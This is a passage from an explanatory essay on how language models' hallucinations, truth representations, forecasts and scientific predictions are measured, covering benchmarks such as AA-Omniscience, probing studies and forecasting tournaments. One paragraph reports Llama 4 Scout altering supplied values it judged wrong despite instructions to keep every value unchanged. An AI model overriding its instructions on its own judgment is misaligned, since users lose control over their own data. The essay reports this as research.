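For current models, the most widely reported figures come from a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, and their instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. Two of the resulting measures are

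index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The index subtracts 1 point for an error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly.

In autumn 2026 this rate differed greatly between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and the company's October announcement about Gemini 4 Carbon gave 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version of the benchmark, lists 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

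For any model that answers most questions correctly, the share of answers that are false is much lower than the hallucination rate, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% should not be read as the share of its answers that are false. Gemini 4 Carbon has an index score of 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 has 48. Combined with the models' hallucination rates, these scores imply the following results.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
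|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Correct, out of all questions | 59% | 65% |
| Incorrect, out of all questions | 5% | 17% |
| Incorrect, out of correct and incorrect answers | 7% | 21% |

So a rate of 50% here means that about one in five of Claude's answers was wrong. The difference from Gemini is still large, but Claude also answered more questions correctly. Gemini leads on the index because an error subtracts as many points as a correct answer adds. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a future version might deduct only half a point per error, partly because a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth among the 36 models they tested. With that change, Gemini and Claude would have about the same score.

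*HalluLens* also reports a hallucination rate, but calculates it by dividing the number of wrong answers by the number of answers given. GPT-4o's rate on PreciseWikiQA was 45% by that definition, and the large Llama's was 27%. The rates for the same replies would be 91% and 17% under the *AA-Omniscience* formula.

Comparisons over time also need care because the questions can change. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues measured a rate of 81% for GPT-5 at high effort, and only three models had an index above zero. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The October version of the benchmark then dropped questions that had become too easy and kept 3,000, so the rise from 51% to 59% between two versions of Astra may partly reflect the change in questions.

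The benchmark is a step towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because its results count in a general ranking that developers cite. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy contributes 10% of the company's Intelligence Index and one minus the hallucination rate contributes 5%. A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 therefore gets 6 + 2.5 = 8.5 points of the index. If it guesses on ten of the declined questions and gets four right, its accuracy rises to 64%, but its hallucination rate rises from 50% to 72%, and its total falls to about 7.8 points. Guesses with a 40% chance of being right would thus lower this model's score. However, the instructions don't state how confident a model should be before answering, so it has to infer the threshold.

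### Near misses and absurd answers

The grading gives some credit for close answers, but only if they are accurate and either too coarse or too detailed. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke in million Btu per short ton, and the reference answer is 24.8. The answer "25" counts as partially correct, so it neither gains nor loses points in the index and does not count as a hallucination. The answers "28.0" and "2,800" would both be incorrect, and each would lose a full point.

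This benchmark usually gives no partial credit for names. For example, a farm in an Arkansas court case was in Faulkner County, so the answer "Polk County" is incorrect. Polk is a real county in Arkansas, but "Tokyo" would get the same grade. Version numbers are graded even more strictly, so "1.5" is incorrect if the reference answer is "1.5.0". A model's score therefore doesn't show whether its errors were reasonable guesses or nonsense.

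A guess counts as not attempted if the model also says that it doesn't know the answer. In an example from the grading instructions, a model says that it doesn't know who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The reference answer is Ginet, but the reply gets no credit for including his name, and it would have had no penalty if both names had been wrong. A reply of "probably Carl Ginet" might be graded differently, because it doesn't admit ignorance.

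### Penalties for guessing and credit for marking it

Penalising every unconfirmed answer makes most sense when the correct answer is already on record. PreciseWikiQA counts answers that the judge cannot verify as hallucinations. This is reasonable because each question comes from a passage that contains its answer, so a reply that the passage doesn't support is very probably wrong. A strict rule also protects readers who copy a hedged answer without its "probably". Artificial Analysis (2025) defends its penalty for wrong guesses about facts but accepts that a failed attempt can still be useful in other work, such as coding.

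The argument is much weaker when no available source settles the question. If every unconfirmed answer loses points, the model can avoid a penalty only by answering "I don't know" when asked about the mayor, and the user never learns that Rosa Lind is the most likely candidate. Someone who can phone the village hall would rather have her name and the 40% probability that it is correct. Answering "Rosa Lind" without the probability would mislead the user six times out of ten.

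The main objection to crediting marked guesses is that a model could add "probably" to every answer without losing points. A stated probability is harder to abuse. If a model assigns 40% to answers that are right 90% of the time, its expected Brier loss is 0.34, compared with 0.09 if it assigns 90%. The tester has to find out eventually which answers were right, so this method works for elections and for experiments that someone will run, but not for questions that nobody will ever settle.

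Kalai and colleagues point out that stated probabilities can also sound unnatural, as when a model says it is 1/365 certain of someone's birthday. Setting a low threshold would avoid most such sentences. For example, the instructions could tell the model to admit ignorance if its best answer has less than a 10% chance of being right, and otherwise to give the answer with its probability. The model would then say "I don't know" when asked about the birthday, but would still give Lind's name and the 40% when asked about the mayor.

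## Whether models tell unfamiliar statements from false ones

A model can say "I don't know" at the right times only if it treats statements it has no information about differently from statements that conflict with what it learned. Its answers may not show this difference, since it could reply "false" to both kinds. Some researchers therefore look for the difference inside the model.

### How a probe works

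A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states, the lists of numbers the model computes at each layer. Training the probe doesn't change the model. The directions that Lepori and colleagues found for possible and impossible events are simple probes that score a sentence by a weighted sum of these numbers. With a constant added to the sum, a probe can classify a single statement by whether its score is positive or negative.

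To train a probe for truth, researchers take true statements, such as "The city of Riga is located in Latvia", and false versions of them. They then choose weights to apply to the model's internal states so that true statements get positive scores and false ones get negative scores. If the probe also classifies new statements correctly, the internal states contain information that correlates with truth.

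A probe trained only on true and false statements also gives a positive or negative score to a statement about a town that doesn't exist, just as a program trained to separate photos of cats from photos of dogs has to label a horse as one or the other. A negative score therefore doesn't show that the model treats the statement as false.

Probes might give unfamiliar statements unusual scores. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) tested this by letting two-way probes abstain. They used *conformal prediction*, which uses a separate set of labelled statements to find the range of scores typical of each class. If a new statement's score fitted neither class or both, they counted the probe's answer as "neither".

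The table gives results for one such probe on two versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters.

| Version of Gemma 2 | True statements labelled true | False statements labelled false | Invented towns: true | Invented towns: false | Invented towns: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 90% | 91% | 7% | 66% | 27% |
| Chat model | 89% | 93% | 79% | 19% | 2% |

The probe worked equally well on real towns in both versions of Gemma, but it classified most statements about invented towns as false in one version and true in the other. This is probably because the probe weights that best separate true statements from false ones happen to put unfamiliar names on different sides in the two versions. Chat training is unlikely to have led Gemma to represent the invented towns as real.

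### Invented towns and medicines

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained probes with a third class. If K is what a model has learned, a statement S is *true* for the model when P(S | K) reaches a chosen threshold, *false* when P(not S | K) reaches a threshold, and *neither* when both fall short. They don't assume that the two probabilities add up to 1, as they would in ordinary probability theory, because a model may have little support for either a statement or its negation. If the probabilities did add up to 1, "neither" would just be the middle of a single scale.

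Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad could not search the models' training data for gaps, so they made up names that should not appear in it. Their program split real town names into groups of three letters, counted which groups followed which, and drew new names from those counts. Of 500 names, they kept the 219 that they could not match to a real town in a geographical database or a web search. They made up countries, medicines and diseases in much the same way and paired the names at random, producing statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" and "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Besides the city and medical collections, a third has statements about the meanings of words, and all three include versions with "not".

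The sAwMIL probe reads the model's internal state at every token. Many earlier probes read it only at the last token, which is often a full stop, even though the statement "Riga is in Latvia" becomes true or false at the word "Latvia". sAwMIL combines three classifiers, each of which separates one class from the other two.

They tested it on 16 models released in 2024, each with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The scores below are average Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 means every label is right and guessing scores about 0.

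| Probe trained on | Tested on towns | Tested on medicines | Tested on words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Medicines | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Words | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.87 |

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad got worse results from asking the models directly than from probing their internal states. On statements about medicines, the chat version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.37 when asked, while a probe scored 0.83. The comparison favours the probe because it had learned from labelled examples. When asked, the model called 46% of the true statements about medicines false and hardly ever chose "neither" for them. This is some evidence of how often a small model rejects obscure truths from memory, although about half of the statements contained "not", which may have confused it.

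The model also called 65% of the statements about invented towns false, which is not clearly a mistake. There is no town called Staakess, so someone could reasonably call it false that Staakess is in Marbate. The label "neither" describes what a model could have learned, while the question was about what is true in the world.

It is also unclear what the probe uses to identify the third class. Every "neither" statement in the data pairs two invented names, while every true or false statement pairs two real ones, so a probe could identify the "neither" statements from their strange names alone. The probe transfers from towns to medicines, so it isn't relying only on how town names are spelled, but the same kind of program generated all the invented names.

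Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether the direction for "true" affects what models write. They shifted a model's internal state along this direction just before the end of a statement, then measured how the probabilities of the correct ending and a random ending changed. With the larger shift, the two changes differed significantly in 41 of 48 combinations of model and statement collection. They didn't run this test on the direction for "neither", so their results don't show whether models use that direction when they answer.

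### Towns from known fiction

A model can be familiar with a town that doesn't exist. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) compared the invented names with names from fiction. One of its statements is "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", about the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob. A model has probably seen the name Bikini Bottom many times in training and has probably never seen the invented name Staakess.

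On average, models gave the highest probability to the final words of true statements, followed by those of false statements about real things, then fiction, then statements with invented names. A ranking by perplexity would therefore tend to put an unfamiliar statement below a false one, and a low position could mean either that the statement is false or that its names are unfamiliar.

In their main experiment, they asked 21 models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither. They then asked again after placing 100 statements of one kind before the question, and measured

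retraction rate = (true statements accepted only the first time) / (true statements accepted the first time)

The table gives the median across models.

| Statements placed before the question | Towns | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with the letter patterns of real names | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with the letter patterns of fictional names | 53% | 67% |
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and true in the story | 17% | 29% |

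After reading about a hundred invented towns, the typical model stopped accepting about half of the real locations it had accepted before. Fiction had a smaller effect. Dies and colleagues interpret this as evidence of a link between familiarity and the stability of a model's beliefs.

However, they count both "false" and "neither" as retractions. After a hundred sentences about nonexistent places, a model might treat the conversation as set in an imaginary world and answer "neither" about Surat. That would be a change in how it interpreted the question rather than in its beliefs about India.

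They also retrained sAwMIL probes with the invented or fictional statements labelled as true. Retraction rates then stayed below 2% for towns and below 8% for words. Retraining changed only the labels given to the probes, not the models' internal states, so these low rates are not evidence that the models' beliefs were stable.

### How well a belief survives other beliefs

A later study, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, measures stability for one statement at a time. Suppose a model gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway", but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief about Oslo is then more fragile than its belief about Paris. For a statement P that the model believes,

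stability(P) = share of other statements x for which P(P | x) stays above the threshold for belief

where x ranges over everything that the model does not disbelieve. To estimate P(P | x), they probe the model's internal state for sentences of the form "Given x, P".

Across 12 chat models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median stability was 0.88 for towns, 0.74 for words and 0.71 for medicines. A belief's probability on its own explained less than half of the variation in stability. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs that were equally probable on their own, the less stable ones moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). This supports the measure, but the count doesn't show how far the beliefs moved.

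A model's stable beliefs can be wrong. Stability is useful when a user disputes that Oslo is in Norway. But a belief about who holds an office can be just as stable and become outdated the day after the training data end, and its stability then makes the model harder to correct.

### Familiar names in an unfamiliar statement

An invented town differs from an unknown fact because its name is unfamiliar and there is no truth about it to discover. "Marcelo is Spanish" on 26 July 2011 is an unknown fact for a model whose data end the day before. The statement is true, and both "Marcelo" and "Spanish" appear many times in the data, but the statement itself does not.

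| Statement | Are the names familiar? | Is there a truth to discover? |
|---|---|---|
| Surat is located in India | Yes | Yes, and it is in the data |
| Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean | Yes | Only within the story |
| Staakess is located in Marbate | No | No |
| Marcelo is Spanish | Yes | Yes, but it is not in the data |

None of these three studies tests the last kind of statement. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that their invented names need further validation as stand-ins for what models don't know, and suggest that future work use facts from after the cutoff. *PROBELM* contains such facts, but it ranks them by perplexity and doesn't examine internal states.

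Researchers could combine the two methods in a direct test by training a three-way probe and applying it to *PROBELM*'s new facts and their alternatives, using models whose cutoffs come before those facts. A probe that relies on unfamiliar names should label "Marcelo is Spanish" true or false, because both names are familiar, while one that detects a lack of information should label it "neither".

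Even a perfect three-way probe would only partly help distinguish hallucinations from plausible unknown facts. "Marcelo is Spanish" and "Marcelo is Chinese" could both fall short of the thresholds for true and false, and would then get the same label as "Staakess is located in Marbate". To find out whether a model treats one of these statements as more plausible than another, researchers would have to compare the scores behind the labels.

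### Data that a model has reason to doubt

Users also give models unfamiliar statements, for instance in a table to summarise or a news article to discuss. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested whether models reproduce such data less faithfully when the data seem wrong. They took little-known facts about the Czech Republic and Slovakia and made two altered versions of most of them. The *counterfactual* version used other real names, places or dates, and the *fictional* version used invented ones. Nine open-weight models had to turn each version into sentences in four languages.

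The models also had to label each input as factual, counterfactual or fictional. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, was right 54.2% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. It labelled only 16% of the inputs fictional, although about 32% were, so it recognised at most half of the fictional ones. Qwen3.5 122B labelled only 9% fictional, so it recognised at most 28% of the fictional inputs. The task is hard because an invented Czech village looks much like a real but obscure one.

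Another language model then rated how faithful each text was to its input, from 1 to 5. Kimi K3, the judge that Kochelka and colleagues trusted most, rated texts from counterfactual inputs 0.049 points lower than texts from factual inputs. When DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judged the same texts, the difference was 0.177 points. On 108 texts that the researchers had not used to tune the judges' instructions, Kimi gave the same rating as human annotators 71.3% of the time, and DeepSeek did so 48.1% of the time.

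Even the small difference Kimi found may not be real. On the texts that people also rated, Kimi was more generous than the annotators by 0.35 points for factual inputs but by only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. That gap of 0.19 is nearly four times the penalty Kimi found for counterfactual inputs. The rated sample was not representative of all the texts, so subtracting one number from the other would be wrong. Still, the models may have been just as faithful to false data as to true data.

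The large models scored about the same on inputs they had labelled counterfactual (4.92) as on those they had labelled factual (4.94), so a failure to notice that the data were false is unlikely to explain their scores. Telling the models to treat all the data as authoritative changed the average score by only 0.012 points.

There were exceptions. Given data that placed the Battle of White Mountain in 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not been born yet. Llama was right in both cases but did not follow its instructions to keep every value unchanged. The same behavior would be harmful if the data were correct and the model's knowledge was out of date.

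### Denying real events

Models can reproduce a statement without classifying it as true. Kochelka's models faithfully wrote up false data, whereas Zhang and Stadie's models, when asked about genuine news from after their cutoffs, often called it fabricated. The two experiments also used different models and texts, but the difference in task probably matters. A model may accurately summarise an article about a recent event, then answer that the event didn't happen if the user asks.

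Such a denial often amounts to applying the closed-world assumption to a period the training data do not cover. The data would not mention an event after the cutoff whether or not it happened, so the model should judge the report by how likely such an event was beforehand and how reliable the report is.

Bayes' rule combines these two considerations:

new odds = old odds × P(report | event happened) / P(report | event did not happen)

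This example uses invented figures. It assumes that a user's claim is 20 times as likely if the event happened as if it did not, and that the ratio is 100 for a report by a good newspaper. The table compares the election of Rosa Lind as village mayor, which had a 40% chance, with a surprising event that had a 0.1% chance.

| Claim | Before any report | After one user's claim | After two independent newspaper reports |
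|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa Lind won | 40% | 93% | More than 99.9% |
| The surprising event happened | 0.1% | 2% | 91% |

A model that reasons perfectly but has only the user's claim to go on would believe that Lind won and doubt that the surprising event happened. If Lind lost and the event did happen, the model would be wrong about both because it judged them by how plausible they were.

### Reducing both errors

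Simply making a model more or less trusting reduces one of these errors but increases the other. A model that accepts only claims with strong evidence will be harder to mislead about Lind, but it will also reject more real news. Shah and colleagues saw this trade-off when they warned judges about an incomplete register.

Better evidence can reduce both errors. In the example, two newspaper reports would settle either claim if they were independent. If one newspaper had copied the other, the second report would add almost nothing, and the surprising event would still have only about a 9% chance of having happened. A model with web search therefore needs to check where reports come from as well as how many there are. The model is also most likely to skip the search when a claim is plausible, because it sees no reason to check.

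Without search, a model can avoid denying real events if it has today's date and its own training cutoff and is allowed to answer "unknown". It could reply that its training data end in June 2026, so it cannot confirm a report from November. That reply is correct whether or not the event happened. For plausible claims, the most useful safeguard is to state where the information came from. For example, "You told me that Rosa Lind won" remains true even if she lost.

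## Forecasts and hypotheses, where unconfirmed statements are wanted

People who ask for forecasts or hypotheses want statements that no source confirms. On 25 July 2011, a factuality checker would have called both "Marcelo will become Spanish" and "Marcelo will become Chinese" unsupported, though only the first was a good forecast. It would also call a new scientific hypothesis unsupported, whether good or bad, until someone runs the experiment.

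A factuality check can still reject a forecast that contradicts known facts, and it can test the facts a model gives as reasons. To grade the forecast itself, a tester needs to know the outcome. The safest method is to record the forecast and wait for the outcome, which can take months or years. A quicker method is to ask about something that has already happened and hide the result from the model. If nobody knows the result, as with most new hypotheses, someone has to run the experiment.

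### Scoring forecasts after the event

Metaculus, a website where people forecast events, runs a tournament that compares professional forecasters with bots built on language models. In the spring 2026 season, 173 bots answered 297 scored questions that resolved between January and May.

Once the outcome of a yes-or-no question is known, the head-to-head score of forecaster A against forecaster B is

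score = 100 × ln(p_A / p_B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities that they gave to what actually happened. Suppose A gave Rosa Lind a 60% chance of becoming village mayor and B gave her 40%. A scores about 41 points if she wins and −41 if she loses. One election says little about who is the better forecaster, so the tournament averages over many questions. Like the Brier score, this rule gives forecasters the best expected result if they state the probabilities they believe.

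*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question that summer. This was a statistical tie, because if the two teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time.

| Season | Professionals' lead, points per question | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 11.3 | Yes |
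| Q4 2024 | 8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | 17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | 20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question where one side gives the eventual outcome a 60% probability, a 20-point lead for the other side is like giving it 73%, and a 0.26-point lead is like giving it 60.2%.

The tie involved only a team of the best bots. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, and professionals took the top four individual places. They held nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result on another benchmark, where the human forecasters have a record of unusual accuracy.

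### How answers leak into tests on past events

A developer who wants to compare two versions of a model this week can't wait for outcomes. Most tests therefore use past events, and the model has to answer as if it were still, say, January 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* describes several ways, besides unreliable training cutoffs, that the outcomes can leak to the model.

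A forecasting question can reveal its own answer when it is reused later as a test. In 2021, someone could sensibly have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. A tester who reused the question in 2025 would have had to know the answer already, and since the Queen would not have turned 100 until 2026, the answer could only be no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published collection and 10% in another had this kind of flaw.

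Questions that testers write afterwards from news reports have a different problem. Newspapers mostly report things that happened, so the question itself can hint at the answer. One question asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular block of Omira Street in Detroit in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Simple classifiers scored over 80% on yes-or-no questions from the same collection.

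Search engines also leak later information, even when results are limited by date. A search limited to the months before October 2024 returned a page about Nihon Hidankyo that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced that October. Even the ranking of correctly dated pages can hint at later events. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently displayed the city's Institute of Virology, presumably because the ranking reflected later interest.

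Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't solve this. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge is too recent. The paper proposes splitting the model's reasoning into atomic claims, dating each one, and basing the forecast only on claims with verified dates. This applies a closed-world assumption for safety, so a claim without a verified date is excluded even if it was common knowledge at the time.

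Forecasting tests, including live tournaments, can also reward luck. Suppose that every question in a test depends on one election with even odds. A forecaster who says 50% each time has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens. One who gives a single candidate a 100% chance has a loss of either 0 or 1, which is worse on average (0.5), but comes first half the time. With enough entrants, the winner is probably someone who made an extreme bet and got lucky. Models can also match human forecasters by copying their forecasts if these are online.

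### Hypotheses from articles that nobody had read together

In science, the idea of finding likely but unrecorded facts in published text is older than language models. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder that restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a program for finding such connections, retraces his reasoning:

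1. A few articles reported that patients with Raynaud's had unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. Other articles, which did not mention Raynaud's in their titles, reported that dietary fish oil made blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
3. So fish oil might relieve Raynaud's.

Swanson called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge", as *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* recounts. In 1985, a checker could have confirmed both premises from the medical literature, but not the conclusion. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* (Wren, 2004) reports that later research showed fish oil could alleviate the symptoms.

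This approach, known as literature-based discovery, produces far too many candidates. Wren searched 12.9 million article records for 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms. About 10.9 million pairs appeared together in at least one record, out of about 6.4 billion possible pairs. Most of the other pairs share some intermediate term, as fish oil and Raynaud's shared blood viscosity. Wren concludes that the hard part is deciding which of these indirect links deserve attention, which requires judging their plausibility.

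### Checking the reasons for a hypothesis

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave language models a similar task in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*. Each question in their benchmark, TruthHypo, is about how two things are related. For a chemical and a gene, for example, the possible answers are a positive correlation, a negative correlation or no relation. The correct answers come from a database of relations extracted from biomedical papers. Xiong and colleagues kept only relations that first appeared in papers from 2024 or later and that several papers reported, and they tested models trained on data from before 2024.

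GPT-4o gave the right relation 61.8% of the time from memory and 67.0% using older papers and an older version of the database. Always choosing the most common answer for each type of pair would score 41%. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, scored only 43.2% from memory.

A third of the 2,024 items have "no relation" as the correct answer, because the database lists no link between the two things. Here too the benchmark makes the closed-world assumption. A model that correctly predicted a link biologists have not yet discovered would be marked wrong.

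The more useful result comes from a second program, KnowHD, which checked the reasons that models gave. It split each explanation into atomic claims and looked for support in papers and relations from before 2023. Its groundedness score is the share of claims for which it found support.

For questions about chemicals and genes, GPT-4o-mini was right 61.0% of the time overall, but 72.8% of the time when more than 80% of the claims in its reasons had support. An ordinary factuality check on the reasons therefore helped to predict which hypotheses were true, even though no source could confirm the hypotheses in advance.

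Choosing hypotheses by how well grounded they were helped only moderately, and not in every setting. When GPT-4o-mini worked from memory, choosing the best-grounded of five hypotheses gave 59.8% accuracy, slightly less than the 61.9% from taking the majority answer. For open-ended hypotheses, two experts compared 54 pairs and judged the better-grounded one more likely to be true 59% of the time, but nobody tested the hypotheses.

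### Predicting the results of experiments

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested models on published results that the models probably hadn't seen. Each item in their benchmark, BrainBench, pairs an abstract from the *Journal of Neuroscience* with a copy in which an editor has changed the main result, for instance from "decreases" to "increases", but left the background and methods alone. As in *PROBELM*, the version with the lower perplexity counts as the model's choice.

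On 200 such pairs, the models averaged 81.4% accuracy and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%, where guessing gives 50%. Counting only answers from people in the top fifth for self-rated expertise on an item raised the human score to 66.2%. Models were right more often when the two perplexities were further apart, so the gap was a useful measure of confidence.

Luo and colleagues argue that blending information from many noisy sources causes hallucinations when a model has to recall a fact, but helps when it has to predict one. They seem right about the mechanism, but if a user asks what a published study found and the model answers with a likely result, the answer still misinforms the user.

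The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so odd wording introduced by the editing can't fully explain their success. However, scientists write the background section of an abstract after they know the result, and may frame it in a way that hints at that result. The neuroscientists saw the same hints, so the comparison with them is fair, but the models' score of 81.4% could overstate how well a model would do with only the plan of an experiment.

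In a follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at BrainBench. Models can therefore learn the patterns they use for this task without reading in the order that people do.

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) set a harder test. They described the set-up of 405 experiments from papers published after March 2025 and asked models to predict the outcome, often as a number or in their own words. Fifteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored between 14% and 26%. Experts in the relevant subfields scored about 20%.

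Recognising a plausible mechanism seems easier for language models than predicting whether something will happen. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, found that GPT-5.4 picked the method behind a later advance from four options 79.2% of the time. It was right only 49.1% of the time, about chance, when asked whether an advance would happen by a given date.

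The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Many questions with the answer "no" are altered versions of real findings. One asks whether a method will show a certain drug effect in mice without prolonging pain relief, and the answer is "no" because pain relief lasted longer in the source study. Another laboratory could have found the opposite with a different drug. GPT-5.4 also did only about one percentage point better on advances from before its training cutoff, which suggests the questions were hard even for a model whose training data might have covered the results.

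### Results that nobody had published

The best protection against leaks is to use results that exist only in a laboratory's own records. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such results in 16 of its 116 tasks and takes the other 100 from recent papers. In one of the 16, the model ranks ten solvents by how well a lithium salt dissolved in them conducts electricity. The models worked as agents, with web access, a computer and up to eight hours for each task.

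Twelve of the thirteen set-ups that Tu and colleagues tested, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, ranked the unpublished experiments significantly better than chance. On the published ones, average rank correlations with the measured results ran from 0.23 to 0.48, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. These scores probably understate what the models can do on ordinary experiments, because the team chose most of those tasks partly for their difficulty, which they judged mainly by GPT-6 Astra's results in a pilot. Letting GPT-6 Astra work nearly five times as long did not improve its rankings.

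These are predictions about experiments that people designed. Testing hypotheses that models come up with themselves is more expensive, and there is less evidence about them. Xiong and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which a language model proposed drug combinations for breast cancer and laboratory experiments validated some of them. Tu and colleagues cite designs by groups of AI agents that laboratory experiments also validated. These results show that models can propose true hypotheses. To find out how often they do, a laboratory would have to report every proposal it tested, including the failures, and test proposals from experts alongside them.

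### The case for a separate measure

Yuan and colleagues want tests of plausibility alongside tests of factual knowledge, and Luo and colleagues want "forward-looking" benchmarks alongside "backward-looking" ones. Their shared argument, with the unstated steps filled in, is roughly this:

1. People sometimes need statements that no source can yet confirm.
2. A factuality check gives all such statements the same verdict, unless they contradict something known.
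3. Some of them are much more likely to be true than others, given what is known.
4. The difference matters to the people who have to act on them.
5. Testers can measure how well a model tracks the difference, by comparing its judgments with later or hidden outcomes.
6. So testers should measure this separately from factual accuracy.

Premise 2 follows from how the checks work. Premise 3 depends on unknown facts being less arbitrary than birthdays, and BrainBench and the forecasting tournaments show that many are. Premise 4 is about cost, as with the chemist who needed about 11 experiments for each discovery instead of 1,000. Premise 5 raises most of the practical problems because of leaks, incomplete databases and the price of laboratory work.

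A chemist can't use a model's score on a quiz about known facts to decide which of that model's hypotheses to test. This would be true even if the models that know the most facts were always the best forecasters, so the argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim that judging plausibility and knowing facts are different abilities.

### Conventional ideas and surprising truths

Rewarding plausibility may favour conventional ideas, and there is some evidence for this. In the experiments by Tu and colleagues, different models' rankings correlated with each other at 0.52 but with the measured results at only 0.33, so the models made many of the same errors. If every laboratory consulted these models, all the laboratories might skip the same experiments. Luo and colleagues warn that scientists might drop a study because a model predicts against it, when the prediction actually points to a gap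 or an error in the literature.

But a probability is only one of the things that a scientist should consider. A hypothesis with an 80% chance of being right and a value of 1 is worth 0.8 on average, while one with a 5% chance and a value of 100 is worth 5. A good probability can even steer people away from safe experiments. The information that a yes-or-no experiment is expected to provide, in bits, is

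H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 1 bit if the forecast is 50% and only 0.29 bits if it is 95%.

The worry is more serious if a benchmark rewards models for proposing hypotheses that turn out to be true. A model could then do well by predicting that a new drug will have side effects. BrainBench avoids this because the tester supplies the options. A test of free-form hypotheses would also need to grade how new or useful they are, which is much harder than truth to judge from an outcome.

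A related objection is that surprising truths get bad scores. Swanson's own discovery is an example. *Enhancing the accuracy of knowledge discovery* describes an attempt to rediscover it by computer from article records from before 1986. Depending on the settings, fish oil ranked between 45th and 141st among the candidates for Raynaud's, so a laboratory that tested only the top ten would have missed it.

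A low score like this has two possible explanations. The evidence available at the time may have been weak, in which case the score was not a mistake, or the judge may have used good evidence badly. The second is more likely for fish oil, because the program worked from which index terms appeared together, while Swanson had noticed that fish oil changed the blood in the opposite direction to the disease. One discovery can't show which explanation is right in general. To find out, a tester has to look at everything that got a similar score, including the many forgotten ideas that ranked near fish oil and led nowhere.

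### Guesses that readers take for findings

The most important objection for hallucination is that readers may mistake a plausible guess for a finding, and a model trained to guess better will make more convincing errors.

The usual reply is that the model can label the guess and attach a probability, as in "untested, but perhaps 30% likely". This works only if the probabilities track how often the guesses are right. For forecasts about public events, the summer tournament is good evidence that they can, at least when a team combines the best bots. For science the evidence is mixed. On BrainBench, models' confidence rose with their accuracy. On SciPredict, Sehwag and colleagues found that models were right about 20% of the time, whatever confidence they stated. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they considered impossible to answer without the experiment to about 80% on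 those they considered very feasible.

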